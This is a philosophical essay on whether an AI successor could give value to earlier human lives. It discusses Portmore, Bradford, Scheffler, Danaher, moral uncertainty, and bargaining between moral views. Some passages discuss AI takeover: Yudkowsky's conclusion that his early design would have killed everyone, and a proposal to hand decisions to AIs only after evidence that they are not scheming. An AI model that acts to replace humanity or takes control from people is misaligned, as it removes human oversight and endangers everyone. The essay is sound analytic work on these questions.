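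A seed delivery could affect the value of years that are already over without changing what happened in them, just as today's rain can make yesterday's forecast true without changing anything the forecaster did. Dorsey also has a more everyday reason to think that an event's value depends on its connections to other events. Winning the Heisman Trophy, an award for the best player in college football, is better for somebody who has trained for years than for somebody who wins it by accident.

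Philosophers who add up moments in the ordinary way will reply that Ana and Clara had equally good lives. Fred Feldman, as Portmore describes his position, thinks the shape of a life matters only if the person notices it and is pleased or displeased. A more recent book chapter, also called *Well-Being and Time*, similarly holds that we should add the good and subtract the bad, and that narrative counts only when it affects our experiences. Neither breeder experienced any difference. Ana's wheat was wonderful for the people who ate it, and we may be mistaking this for a benefit to Ana.

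Velleman argues against valuing a life by simply adding up the well-being in it. If we did, an unhappy childhood would permanently lower the total a life could reach, and a happy one would be a gain already secured. But when we read the first chapters of a biography, we don't think the subject is already "fifteen years to the good". This argument isn't decisive, because a defender of addition can reply that there is usually plenty of time to make up for a bad start, so the early years determine very little of a life's total value.

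To test whether we are confusing Ana's good with other people's, we can suppose that a rival's wheat would have fed the same millions if hers hadn't. Her success then makes no difference to how much anyone eats. People who still think her life went better than Clara's have a reason to side with Velleman, Portmore or Dorsey, while those who no longer think so should side with the adders. Both groups agree that the breeders' retirements were worth having, whatever happened to the seeds.

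### What success can redeem

On Portmore's account, a person makes a sacrifice when she knowingly chooses what is worse for her to make some desired end more likely. If a dog bites a lonely man and he falls in love with someone he meets in the emergency room, he is lucky, but he hasn't made a sacrifice that could be redeemed. *Prudential Redemption and Its Significance* (Liu 2024) also argues that redemption requires more than the earlier event causing the later one.

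The success must also be something the person would have thought worth the cost. Portmore imagines a Dr Smith who neglects her family for decades to find a cure for Alzheimer's disease. She finds one, but she has a heart attack on the way to publish it, and a stranger who objects to her use of fetal stem cells destroys her notes. Her sacrifices were in vain despite her great discovery, because her aim was to cure people. By contrast, prisoners of war who build a bridge mainly to feel human again may not have wasted their efforts, even if their own side blows it up.

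Most people in history never made such sacrifices for a successor. The Egyptian farmer grew wheat to feed his family, the girl with the abscess didn't choose to suffer, and forced labourers would have chosen to stay at home. A successor might redeem the sacrifices of engineers who gave up their weekends for it, but it couldn't redeem most human suffering in this way. Portmore leaves open a broader view on which any hardship is less bad if it has some point, even when nobody chose it. That view would cover more people, but many others suffered in ways that contributed to nothing.

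An even greater problem for the defender is that redemption may stop a sacrifice from being bad, but never makes it better than no sacrifice. So even if History B's successor redeemed all of B's misery, that misery wouldn't make B better than a history without it. Sacrifice, like the unfairness to the king's builders, also requires that people had something good to lose.

Portmore's view also implies that costs we can't recover can give us a reason to act, which should worry anyone who applies the view to history. Economists usually say we should ignore such costs, so the money we have spent on a concert ticket is no reason to go if we would rather stay at home. Portmore thinks it can be a reason, because going may prevent the money from having been spent in vain. He notes that people reason the same way about wars when they want to send more soldiers so that others won't have died for nothing.

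Suppose someone has already sacrificed 60 for a project, and sacrificing another 60 would give it a 50 per cent chance of success. If she stops, she has lost 60 for nothing. If she continues, she has an even chance of redeeming both sacrifices or losing 120, so her expected loss is also 60. If she continues and fails, the same reasoning would allow her to risk another 120. When one person reasons like this, at least the losses are her own. If the project passed from one generation to the next, each generation would have to risk its own happiness to redeem the sacrifices of people who had already died. Even if those people would benefit, it is far from obvious that the living owe them this much.

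### The value of the work itself

Gwen Bradford thinks that difficult work can be valuable whether or not it succeeds. In *Featured Philosop-her*, Bradford (2016) defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product. The product needn't be worth anything. Climbing Mount Everest is a great achievement, for example, even though standing on top of it does nobody any good.

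Difficulty is essential to an achievement, and reaching a mountaintop by helicopter isn't much of one. Difficulty can vary from person to person, so tying shoelaces may be an achievement for someone with one arm. Competence also matters, because a difficult process can succeed by accident. In Bradford's *Failure*, a man who has never played golf faces the wrong way and hits the ball wildly. A bird catches it and drops it into the hole, but he hasn't achieved a hole-in-one.

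Bradford explains the value of achievement with a version of perfectionism that counts the will, as well as reason, among our central capacities. Doing something difficult uses the will, and doing it competently uses reason. People use both before they finish, so much of an achievement's value lies in the work. A good product, such as a cure for cancer, makes the achievement even more valuable.

On this account, Clara's 20 years of plant breeding were an achievement if they were difficult and competent, even though her seeds burned. Bradford thinks success would have made them better, because practical reason exists to attain ends as well as to pursue them. She also thinks failure can be bad in itself, not just a lack of success, though a failure can still be good overall. Her example is a partly fictional Alexander Graham Bell, who set out to make a hearing aid and ended up with the telephone.

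A reader may doubt that difficulty is good for its own sake. Washing clothes by hand is harder than using a machine, but few of us feel we miss out by using one. Bradford replies that people do bake their own bread and brew their own beer when they could buy better, and that we mostly leave our laundry to machines because we have more valuable things to achieve. This reply only partly supports the value of difficulty, since people may like baking for its skill and its smell. But those who are unsure about difficulty can still accept that skilled work is worth doing, and that is enough for the project to have some value before it ends.

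If creating a successor is an achievement in Bradford's sense, part of its value lies in the engineers' work, so the claim that nothing before the successor has value is false. The claim that this achievement is the only source of value is also false on her account, because she counts the lives of subsistence farmers and full-time parents as lives of achievement. A defender can say that "the achievement" refers only to the finished successor, but in Bradford's terms the successor is only the product of an achievement.

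### If nobody came after us

A single life can gain from a success that comes after it ends, as Ana's seems to. Samuel Scheffler makes a much broader claim in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), where "afterlife" means the lives of other people after we die. Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* describes one of the two cases Scheffler relies on, in which you will live a long and normal life but know that an asteroid will destroy all human life 30 days after your death. Scheffler thinks this knowledge would be devastating. A scientist might see little point in looking for a cure that nobody would live to use, and an artist might lose interest in a painting that nobody would be there to see.

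Some of your distress would be about the people you love, who would die in the collision. Scheffler's other case, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, removes this complication. Everyone already alive can live out a normal life, but human beings have become infertile and no more children will be born. Scheffler expects that people would still despair. We already know that everyone now alive will die, and most of us stay cheerful anyway, so the existence of strangers who haven't been born yet seems to matter to us more than we realise.

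According to Danaher, Scheffler concludes that our idea of a good human life assumes that it belongs to a "chain of lives and generations". If the chain ended, our lives would lose much of their meaning and value. At first Scheffler makes this claim only about our attitudes, but he later suggests that the actual survival of humanity matters too. If you learned that an asteroid was going to wipe out humanity, you wouldn't think that taking a pill to make you believe otherwise could save the value of your life.

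In a commentary in the same book, Susan Wolf questions whether the despair would be justified. She discusses Alvy Singer, the boy in *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. We laugh at him because such a distant end is no reason to stop. But if humanity's eventual end doesn't make our activities pointless, it isn't clear why an earlier end should. People in the infertile world might reasonably decide to look after one another and go on playing music.

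Scheffler replies, roughly, that a near end and a remote one can reasonably affect us differently. We do research and keep up traditions assuming that others will continue them for a long time, and an end billions of years away doesn't threaten that assumption. This is a good answer for cancer research, which loses its purpose if there are no future patients. It is less convincing for a string quartet that wants to play this evening. Wolf's objection therefore suggests that a lot of value doesn't depend on later people, though it doesn't refute the claim that much of what we value does.

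Mark Johnston asks in *Is Life a Ponzi Scheme?* (2014) whether value could always depend on later people. A Ponzi scheme pays its early investors with money from later ones, and it collapses when nobody new joins. The worry is that value would collapse in the same way:

1. The lives of each generation have value only if they lead to another generation whose lives have value.
2. There will be a last generation.
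3. So the lives of the last generation have no value.
4. So the lives of the generation before it have no value either, and the same is true of every earlier generation.

The value disappears here because the series ends. This is the counterpart of the postponement problem, in which the series never reached anything good because it never ended.

Scheffler can reject the first step, because he says only that much, not all, of the value of our lives depends on later people. Suppose each generation's lives are worth 3 because of things that need no future, such as comfort and friendship, and another 7 if a further generation follows. The last generation's lives are then worth 3 and everyone else's are worth 10, so the last generation's loss doesn't reduce the value of earlier lives.

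Someone who says that earlier lives matter *only* because of what they lead to can't give this reply, since the 3 would have to be 0. They could reply instead that the chain ends with a successor whose existence is good in itself. Similarly, a Ponzi scheme would be harmless if somebody with a real fortune joined at the end and paid everyone. So Johnston's argument doesn't defeat the claim that a successor gives value to everything before it. But it does show that the successor's value can't depend on what comes next, and we then need an explanation of why the value of our own lives must depend on what comes after us.

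### Artificial offspring and unfinished projects

If later people can give meaning to our lives, perhaps artificial people can too. Danaher argues for this in five steps:

1. The lives that continue after we die are an important source of meaning in our own lives.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to preserve what gives our lives value and meaning.
3. So we have reason to pursue projects that make it more likely that such lives will continue.
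4. Creating artificial offspring is more likely to achieve this, in a way that preserves meaning, than having biological children.
5. So we have reason to create artificial offspring.

Danaher's model is Data, the android in *Star Trek* who builds himself a daughter. He uses "artificial offspring" to mean beings that perceive the world much as we do and care about similar things, but are less vulnerable to disease and frailty. He is interested in what they would contribute to the meaning of people's lives now, whereas Shiller argues from how good the artificial lives would be. Danaher doesn't claim that we have a duty to create them, because we may have stronger reasons not to.

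The fourth step is the most doubtful. A body that never catches influenza is an advantage in an epidemic, but a disaster that destroyed our farms might also destroy the factories that make spare parts. We could also have both kinds of offspring, which would probably be safer than relying on one. That is a reason to add artificial descendants to the biological ones rather than replace them, and even that reason would disappear if the artificial ones were likely to endanger everybody else.

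The first step limits what the offspring can be like. Unlike Scheffler, Danaher allows them to be non-human, but he agrees that they must share at least some of our values and needs. A being as far above us as we are above rodents might have no use for our medicine or interest in our songs. If so, it could be magnificent without adding any meaning to our lives. The argument therefore supports a successor like Data much better than it supports the kind Faggella hopes for.

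Danaher's argument also reverses the sole-source view, on which our lives are a means to the later achievement. He sees creating a successor as a way to make our own lives more meaningful, so he must think that they can already have meaning.

Jonathan Knutzen develops a related idea in *Unfinished Business* (2023), starting from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's suggestion that it would be a pity if humanity died out soon, because it would leave important business unfinished. This loss is different from the absence of happy people in the future. For example, humanity has worked for centuries to understand nature, and no single generation can complete such a project. If we died out tomorrow, we would leave it unfinished, as Clara left her wheat.

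A successor might not be able to complete our projects for us. It could achieve the aim that somebody should understand the universe, but not the aim that human beings should learn to live together justly. Even in science, it may matter how the answer is reached. A theory that grows out of centuries of human work is like the politician's election victory, but one that a machine works out from scratch may be more like his lottery win.

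Unfinished business gives us a reason to continue only if it was worth starting. Nobody thinks it would be a tragedy to leave a collection of bottle tops half-finished. We think the unfinished state of physics matters because physics has already taught us a great deal and people have found it fascinating. So an appeal to humanity's unfinished projects supports the view that a successor could make the past better, but it assumes that the past wasn't worthless.

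### Good for its own sake or merely useful

Suppose a medieval weaver lives happily and, centuries later, her descendants help create a successor. A defender may say that her life had value because of the successor, but "because of" can mean two things.

It may mean that the successor makes her life good for its own sake. Her life then has final value, even if some of that value, like that of Lincoln's pen, comes from something outside it. The successor therefore isn't the only bearer of final value, and the exclusivity claim is false. The nothing-before claim is also false, because the weaver's life ended long before the successor arrived. This holds whether the value belongs to her days, as Dorsey's method of adding would suggest, or to her whole life, as Velleman thinks.

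It may instead mean only that the weaver's life was useful. The sole-source view already allowed for this, so the defender has only described her life more politely.

The defender could drop the claim that the achievement is the only source of value, and hold that earlier lives are good for their own sake, but only if a successor eventually comes. This different view is still hard to believe. People on two planets might live exactly alike until the year 2999. In 3000, engineers on the first planet switch on their successor, but a fault destroys the one on the second. On this view, every happy marriage on the first planet was good and those on the second were worthless, even if the couples died centuries before anyone knew about the fault.

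Velleman, Portmore and Dorsey think that later events can change how much our efforts and sacrifices contribute to a good life, but none of them thinks that a life needs a later success before anything in it can be good. On the simple figures above, Clara's seeds may have made her life worse by as much as 60, but her 20 years of retirement were still worth 120.

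## Choosing when unsure which view is right

Few readers will be certain the sole-source view is true, but some may hesitate to rule it out. Suppose a civil servant gives it a 5 per cent chance and has to advise on a programme that would make people worse off today but make a successor slightly more likely. She can't ignore the 5 per cent, because if the view is true, only the chance of a successor matters.

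### Building a successor to find out

She might hope that the successor could settle the question itself. Yudkowsky argued for something like this when he was young. Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* that our role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors", and that each generation of smarter minds might last only months or days before creating the next. He didn't claim to know what the ultimate ends of existence were, although this sounds like the sole-source view. He wrote that we might live to see those ends, "whatever" they are.

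Yudkowsky (1998) had already set out the reasoning in a message to an email list. We start with no goals at all. Either something has value or nothing does. Let q be the chance that something does, and V the value an act would then have. The expected value of the act is

q × V + (1 − q) × 0 = q × V.

The second term is zero for every act, so it can't affect which act is best. If one act would be worth 10 and another 4, the first is better whether q is 0.9 or 0.01. We can therefore act as if something matters. We don't know what it is, but a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than ours, could probably work it out. Yudkowsky thought it would then do what was right, so we should build one.

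In this argument, the successor is valuable only as a means of discovering what matters and bringing it about. If we already knew what matters and could bring it about ourselves, the argument would give us no reason to build a successor. Yudkowsky's derivation ends with superintelligence as a "subgoal", a means to something else, although he called the Singularity, the arrival of superhuman intelligence, his "root supergoal". In *Dreams of Transcendence*, Yudkowsky (1999) hoped that the ultimate good would turn out to include "endless growth for every human being".

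Nobody can consistently use this argument and also be confident in the sole-source view, because the argument starts from the premise that we don't know what matters. The superintelligence might report that friendship had been good all along, in which case plenty of value would have existed before the superintelligence did.

The argument also needs some large premises about moral truth and motivation:

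1. Moral questions have answers that are the same for everyone and don't depend on anyone's opinions.
2. We don't know these answers, and we have no better way to find them than by building a superintelligence.
3. A superintelligence would find them.
4. It would then act on them.

Yudkowsky defended the first premise by arguing that if it is false, there is no true reason why he shouldn't do what he wants, which is to act as if it were true. But other people want other things. Fabulich (1999) objected in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* that value might exist without being objective, because some things might have value for one person and not for another. He imagined an AI breaking him down for spare parts, which could be good for the AI and bad for him. If value is subjective, both judgments would be right.

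The possibility that value is subjective still affects the choice, because a possibility can be ignored only if it makes every act equally good. Suppose Fabulich thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that value is objective and the AI would be worth 10, a 40 per cent chance that nothing matters, and a 10 per cent chance that value is subjective and the AI would be worth −100 to him. The project's expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × (−100) = −5, so he should oppose it.

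The second premise is doubtful because we already seem to know some simple moral truths, such as that it is wrong to torture an innocent person for a little fun. Someone can reply that if this is true, the superintelligence will discover it too and act accordingly, but that reply depends entirely on the fourth premise.

Philosophers disagree about whether moral knowledge has to motivate anyone. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, explains the two positions. Internalists think that believing stealing is wrong must make you at least somewhat more reluctant to steal, while externalists think you could sincerely believe it and be no more reluctant than before. If externalists are right, a superintelligence could know every moral truth and not be motivated by any of them. Even internalism isn't enough for the argument, since a mind might avoid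 learning truths that would change what it wants.

### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky's doubts began with a seemingly minor flaw. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalls wondering in 2000 whether some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. His first reply was that if life is meaningless, nothing is right, so respecting this preference wouldn't be right either.

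But Yudkowsky had also believed that nobody could have a good reason to fight over who built the superintelligence, and now these people had one. They could support a rival project that would protect them in the meaningless case, and the conflict might obstruct his own project even if life had a meaning. Brian Atkins, who was funding his institute, might be one of them. Yudkowsky therefore tried to design a fallback morality for the AI, which forced him to think in detail about how a machine would come to value anything. He later decided that he had assumed, without justification, that the right thing to do is whatever some argument could persuade every possible mind to do.

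*My Naturalistic Awakening* describes how the rest of the argument collapsed. Yudkowsky was writing a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forced events toward a particular outcome without any thought. He compared this effect with human intelligence and natural selection, and arrived at the general idea of an optimisation process, which narrows the future to a small part of what is possible. The process's ranking of outcomes determines which part, and an engineer could give a machine any ranking, including one based on the number of paperclips. A more intelligent machine would be better at achieving the outcome it ranked highest, but that outcome need not be more valuable.

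Yudkowsky concluded that his old design would have killed everyone and turned everything within its reach into generic tools that would benefit no one, such as stored energy and computers with no programs to run.

His change of mind leaves open whether a superintelligence could discover moral truths, if there are any. He gave up only the idea that it would automatically act on them. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defends a related proposal that doesn't rely on this idea. We should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, on this view, provided that they change their values in response to good moral arguments. Such AIs could be kinder, more intelligent and much faster than we are. But Bentham's Bulldog thinks we should first have strong evidence that they aren't scheming, that they are good at philosophy, that their preferences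 are stable and that they have made good decisions when less was at stake, for example in running a company.

These precautions make the proposal much more sensible than Yudkowsky's. They also require us to recognise good moral reasoning, which we couldn't do if we knew nothing about morality. The case for handing over decisions is still instrumental, so it doesn't support the exclusivity claim.

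### Adding up reasons from different views

The civil servant has to give her advice before anyone has built a superintelligence. She could treat moral views as she treats weather forecasts, and give more weight to the ones she thinks more likely to be right. An option's choiceworthiness on a view is how strong the reasons for choosing it would be if that view were true. She multiplies this by her credence in the view, meaning how probable she thinks it is, and adds up the results. Philosophers call this approach maximising expected choiceworthiness. With two views, the expected choiceworthiness of an option o is

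E(o) = p₁ × c₁(o) + p₂ × c₂(o),

where p₁ and p₂ are her credences and c₁ and c₂ are the option's choiceworthiness on each view.

Suppose she gives the other 95 per cent to a pluralist view, and the programme would raise the probability of a successor by 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. She puts each view on a scale where the best and worst histories differ by 1. The successor is then worth 1 on the sole-source view. Let it be worth 0.5 on the pluralist view, with the other 0.5 depending on whether the era before it is good or miserable. The programme does a fifth of the damage that would turn the good era into the miserable one, which counts as −0.1. Compared with doing nothing, the programme gets

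- 0.05 × 0.001 × 1 = 0.00005 from the sole-source view
- 0.95 × (0.001 × 0.5 − 0.1) = −0.094525 from the pluralist view.

The total is about −0.094, so she should advise against the programme. On this scale, she would have to be more than 99 per cent confident in the sole-source view for the total to be positive.

Now suppose a colleague tells her that the stakes are a million times larger on the sole-source view. That view's contribution becomes 0.05 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 50, and the total is about +50. Her advice reverses, although her credences and the programme's effects are unchanged. Any multiplier above about 1,900 would reverse it.

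It is hard to see how she could find the multiplier. She can compare the differences in value between histories within each view, but neither view gives her a way to compare them across views. It's a bit like asking whether losing your queen in chess is worse than losing a set in tennis.

She could try to find something that has the same value on both views, most obviously the successor. The sole-source view implies that everything else is worth nothing, but it doesn't imply that a successor is better than pluralists think. A pluralist who came to accept the sole-source view could replace her figures for friendship and pain with zeros and leave the successor at 0.5. The sole-source view would then contribute only 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.000025, and the programme would still be a bad idea.

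The colleague can't match the views on the value of human happiness, because its value is zero on the sole-source view and no multiplier turns zero into a positive number. He could instead say that a successor would be a million times better than pluralists have realised. But this is the outweighing claim, and a pluralist who accepted it would already support the programme. A good argument for such a large number would therefore not be an argument for the sole-source view.

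Often the scale doesn't matter. If two options give a successor exactly the same chance, the sole-source view ranks them equally and doesn't affect the choice, just as the meaningless case didn't in Yudkowsky's argument. So even someone who is 99 per cent confident in the view should prefer History A to History B, because the remaining 1 per cent gives her a reason to avoid ages of misery and the view gives her no reason not to.

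### Limiting the influence of one view

Matching the views on the successor works because both value it. For views that don't value any of the same things, we need another method. We could decide that each view's stakes are equally large, as the civil servant did when she gave both a range of 1.

Several methods can equalise the stakes, and they give different results. With each view's range set to 1, Histories A, B, C and D are worth 1, 1, 0 and 0 on the sole-source view, and 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on the pluralist view. The standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is then 0.5 on the sole-source view but only about 0.35 on the pluralist view. If we equalise the standard deviations instead of the ranges, the pluralist view counts for about 1.4 times as much, and the programme's total falls from about −0.094 to about −0.134. Adding more histories to the list would change the figure again.

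One problem with equalising the stakes across views is that more may really be at stake on some views than on others. Suppose a man becomes convinced that fish suffer as much as people do. He now thinks there is far more suffering in the world than he used to. If we scale down the stakes on his new view until they are no larger than on his old one, human suffering has to count for much less than it did before, even though he has learned nothing about humans.

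Another response is to imagine a moral parliament, in which delegates represent each view in proportion to our credence in it. The civil servant's parliament has 5 delegates for the sole-source view and 95 for the pluralist view. They debate, bargain and vote, and she does what they decide without having to put the views on a single scale.

The programme loses by 95 votes to 5, but the five delegates could gain influence by bargaining. They care about pensions and parks only as a means, so they can trade away their votes on nearly everything. The pluralists value the successor too, and would accept a loss of up to 0.0005 for a rise of 0.001 in its chances. If the five also helped them in a close vote on pensions, the pluralists might accept a loss of 0.0006, but not the programme's loss of 0.1.

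The drawback is that someone has to choose the parliament's rules, and the result may depend on them as much as it depended on the scale. Without bargaining, 51 delegates can ignore the other 49 on every question. If bargaining is allowed, somebody must decide whether delegates may make threats, and since no real negotiation takes place, the civil servant has to guess what the delegates would agree to.

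Bentham's Bulldog recommends that, if there are no moral facts, AIs should decide as if in a parliament where each view has seats in proportion to how many people would hold it after ideal reflection. These seats represent what different people value, whereas the civil servant's represent her own uncertainty. In the example, half the seats go to people who want the greatest total well-being. Some version of the view that what matters is how people fare, not how many there are, gets 30 per cent. The other 20 per cent go to people who think a new life is good only if its well-being is above a certain level. A sole-source view would get a seat only if somebody still held it after ideal reflection.

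The civil servant could also refuse to let a small credence in enormous stakes decide the matter. Philosophers call a way of choosing fanatical if a tiny chance of a large enough prize always beats a very good result that is almost certain. To avoid fanaticism, the civil servant could ignore tiny chances or limit how large any view's stakes can be.

Ignoring tiny chances doesn't help her much, because 5 per cent isn't tiny. The chance that the view is true and the programme also makes the difference is much smaller, at 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000, but if we ignored every risk that small, we wouldn't wear a seat belt on a short drive. A thousand programmes of this size could also together raise the chance of a successor from zero to 100 per cent, and she would have dismissed each of them as too small to matter.

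A limit on the stakes has a similar problem. If the sole-source view can count for at most 1,000 times what it did on the scale of 1, it contributes 0.05 and the programme is a bad idea. If the limit is 2,000, it contributes 0.1 and the programme is a good one. Whoever sets the limit has to explain why it isn't a little higher or lower.

These are serious problems, but fanaticism is worse than it first appears. Someone can always think of an extreme view on the other side, so the advice comes to depend on who can think of the biggest number. Suppose the civil servant gives one chance in a million to a view on which harm to people alive today is a billion times as bad as pluralists think. The programme's damage then adds 0.000001 × 1,000,000,000 × (−0.1) = −100 to the total, which falls from +50 to −50.

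### Waiting before an irreversible choice

The civil servant could try to improve her credences before acting on them. Some longtermists recommend that humanity as a whole do this through a long reflection, a period of perhaps many centuries in which people protect themselves from catastrophe, avoid choices they can't undo and work out what matters. People could carry on with most of their business, since decisions such as introducing a tax can be reversed, unlike human extinction.

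A simple example shows why waiting can be valuable. Suppose an irreversible step, such as replacing humanity, is equally likely to turn out to be worth 10 or −10, and never taking it is worth 0. Taking it now has an expected value of 0. If a century of thought would reveal the answer, people could wait and then take the step only if it was good, so waiting has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 = 5. Even with a 20 per cent chance that a disaster will prevent them from ever taking it, waiting is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4.

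But if people are already 90 per cent confident that the step is good, taking it now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, while waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.2. Delay is a mistake if we are fairly sure that the step is good and the world is dangerous enough. Delay also has downsides that the example leaves out, such as the deaths of people whom a successor might have cured.

Careful people also worry that somebody careless will act first. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky says he used to argue that if a project delays to work on safety, others that ignore safety will overtake it. He came to suspect that people who say this fear losing the race, while the possibility of killing everyone themselves isn't quite real to them. He may be right about the psychology, but both dangers could be real. If they are, careful projects need a way to slow down the careless ones as well as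 themselves.

Someone who holds the sole-source view should object to waiting only if it makes the achievement less likely or less good. A successor that arrives a thousand years late needn't be any less valuable, and on this view nothing good or bad happens in the meantime. A pluralist cares more about how people live while they wait, and should be in more of a hurry if the era is miserable and the successor would end the misery.

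Even a very long reflection might not produce agreement. Forethought argues that, even under reasonably good conditions, most people with power are unlikely to come to hold the correct moral view and want to act on it. People today agree about a lot, but mostly about things like health and wealth, which are useful whatever you want. Those who think that only pleasure is good and those who think we should get what we want can both support a new hospital. But if technology let us redesign our lives completely, the first group might choose a uniform state of bliss in which nobody had many desires left, which the second group might consider a disaster.

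We have also done very little moral reflection so far, and people whose moral views are close now may end up far apart after much more of it. If there is a correct morality, most people may find it so alien that they won't want to follow it. If there isn't, people who start with different intuitions have little reason to reach the same view. Even two classical utilitarians would need to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

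These are good reasons not to expect everyone to agree, but reflection could still be worthwhile. Forethought accepts that advanced AI would probably help people correct factual errors and obvious mistakes in reasoning. Someone who believes the sole-source view because she has confused it with the outweighing claim could quickly discover her mistake.

### Dividing the future between views

If people keep disagreeing, they may be able to trade. Forethought gives the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about reducing litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better as a result.

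The same could happen on a much larger scale. Most people might be satisfied with a happy society that fills the Milky Way, while a small group wants as much well-being as possible. If the majority takes our galaxy and the minority takes all the others we can reach, each group gets almost everything it wants. Groups could also share the same resources. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could create beings that have plenty of both. Partly because of arguments like these, MacAskill now expects that if humanity survives, the future will have 5 to 10 per cent of the value it could have, up from his earlier estimate of less than 1 per cent.

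Trade helps much less if both sides always want more resources and want to use them differently. Two groups that each want to fill the universe with temples, but to different gods, have little to offer each other, although their values look very similar. Either could more easily make a deal with someone who mainly cares about the environment.

Whether a believer in the sole-source view could accept this kind of bargain depends on what she thinks the achievement is. If it is the existence of one magnificent successor, she should find it easy to agree, because she might need only a single star system and some protection from disasters. Everyone else could have the remaining galaxies, and she would lose almost nothing. Forethought recommends giving a small share of resources to views that are this easy to satisfy. The civil servant, who gives the sole-source view a 5 per cent chance of being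 right, could support such a deal because it would guard against that possibility while using few resources.

If the successor gets better as it gains resources, the believer will regret every galaxy that goes to humans. But pluralists may value the successor too, particularly if it has friends and enjoys music, so the two sides could still agree on how to use some of the resources.

Dividing space between the views cannot work if one of them requires the successor to replace humanity everywhere. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a deal in which current human values govern the nearby region of space and distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. Someone who thinks history has failed unless humans give up control completely would have to reject this deal, because humans would still control the nearby region.

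These deals are about space, but the civil servant's problem was about what happens to people before there is a successor. The believer can concede a lot here, because she thinks the present era has value only as a means. She could agree to good hospitals, a ban on forced labour and several centuries of reflection. In return, the pluralists could improve the chance of a successor by helping to protect the project from wars and accidents.

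It is hard to ensure that she keeps her promise. If breaking it would make the achievement even slightly more likely, her view gives her a reason to break it and none to keep it. She could also threaten to torture people unless everyone else gave her more resources. On her view, carrying out the threat would be bad only if it made the achievement less likely.

Forethought says it has not studied threats closely, but warns that on many views of value, carrying out threats with even a small share of the future's resources could destroy most of the future's value. Superintelligence might make unbreakable contracts possible, and it could then be safe to bargain with a convinced believer. Until then, it would be much safer to bargain with someone like the civil servant, who is 95 per cent confident that torture is bad for its own sake.
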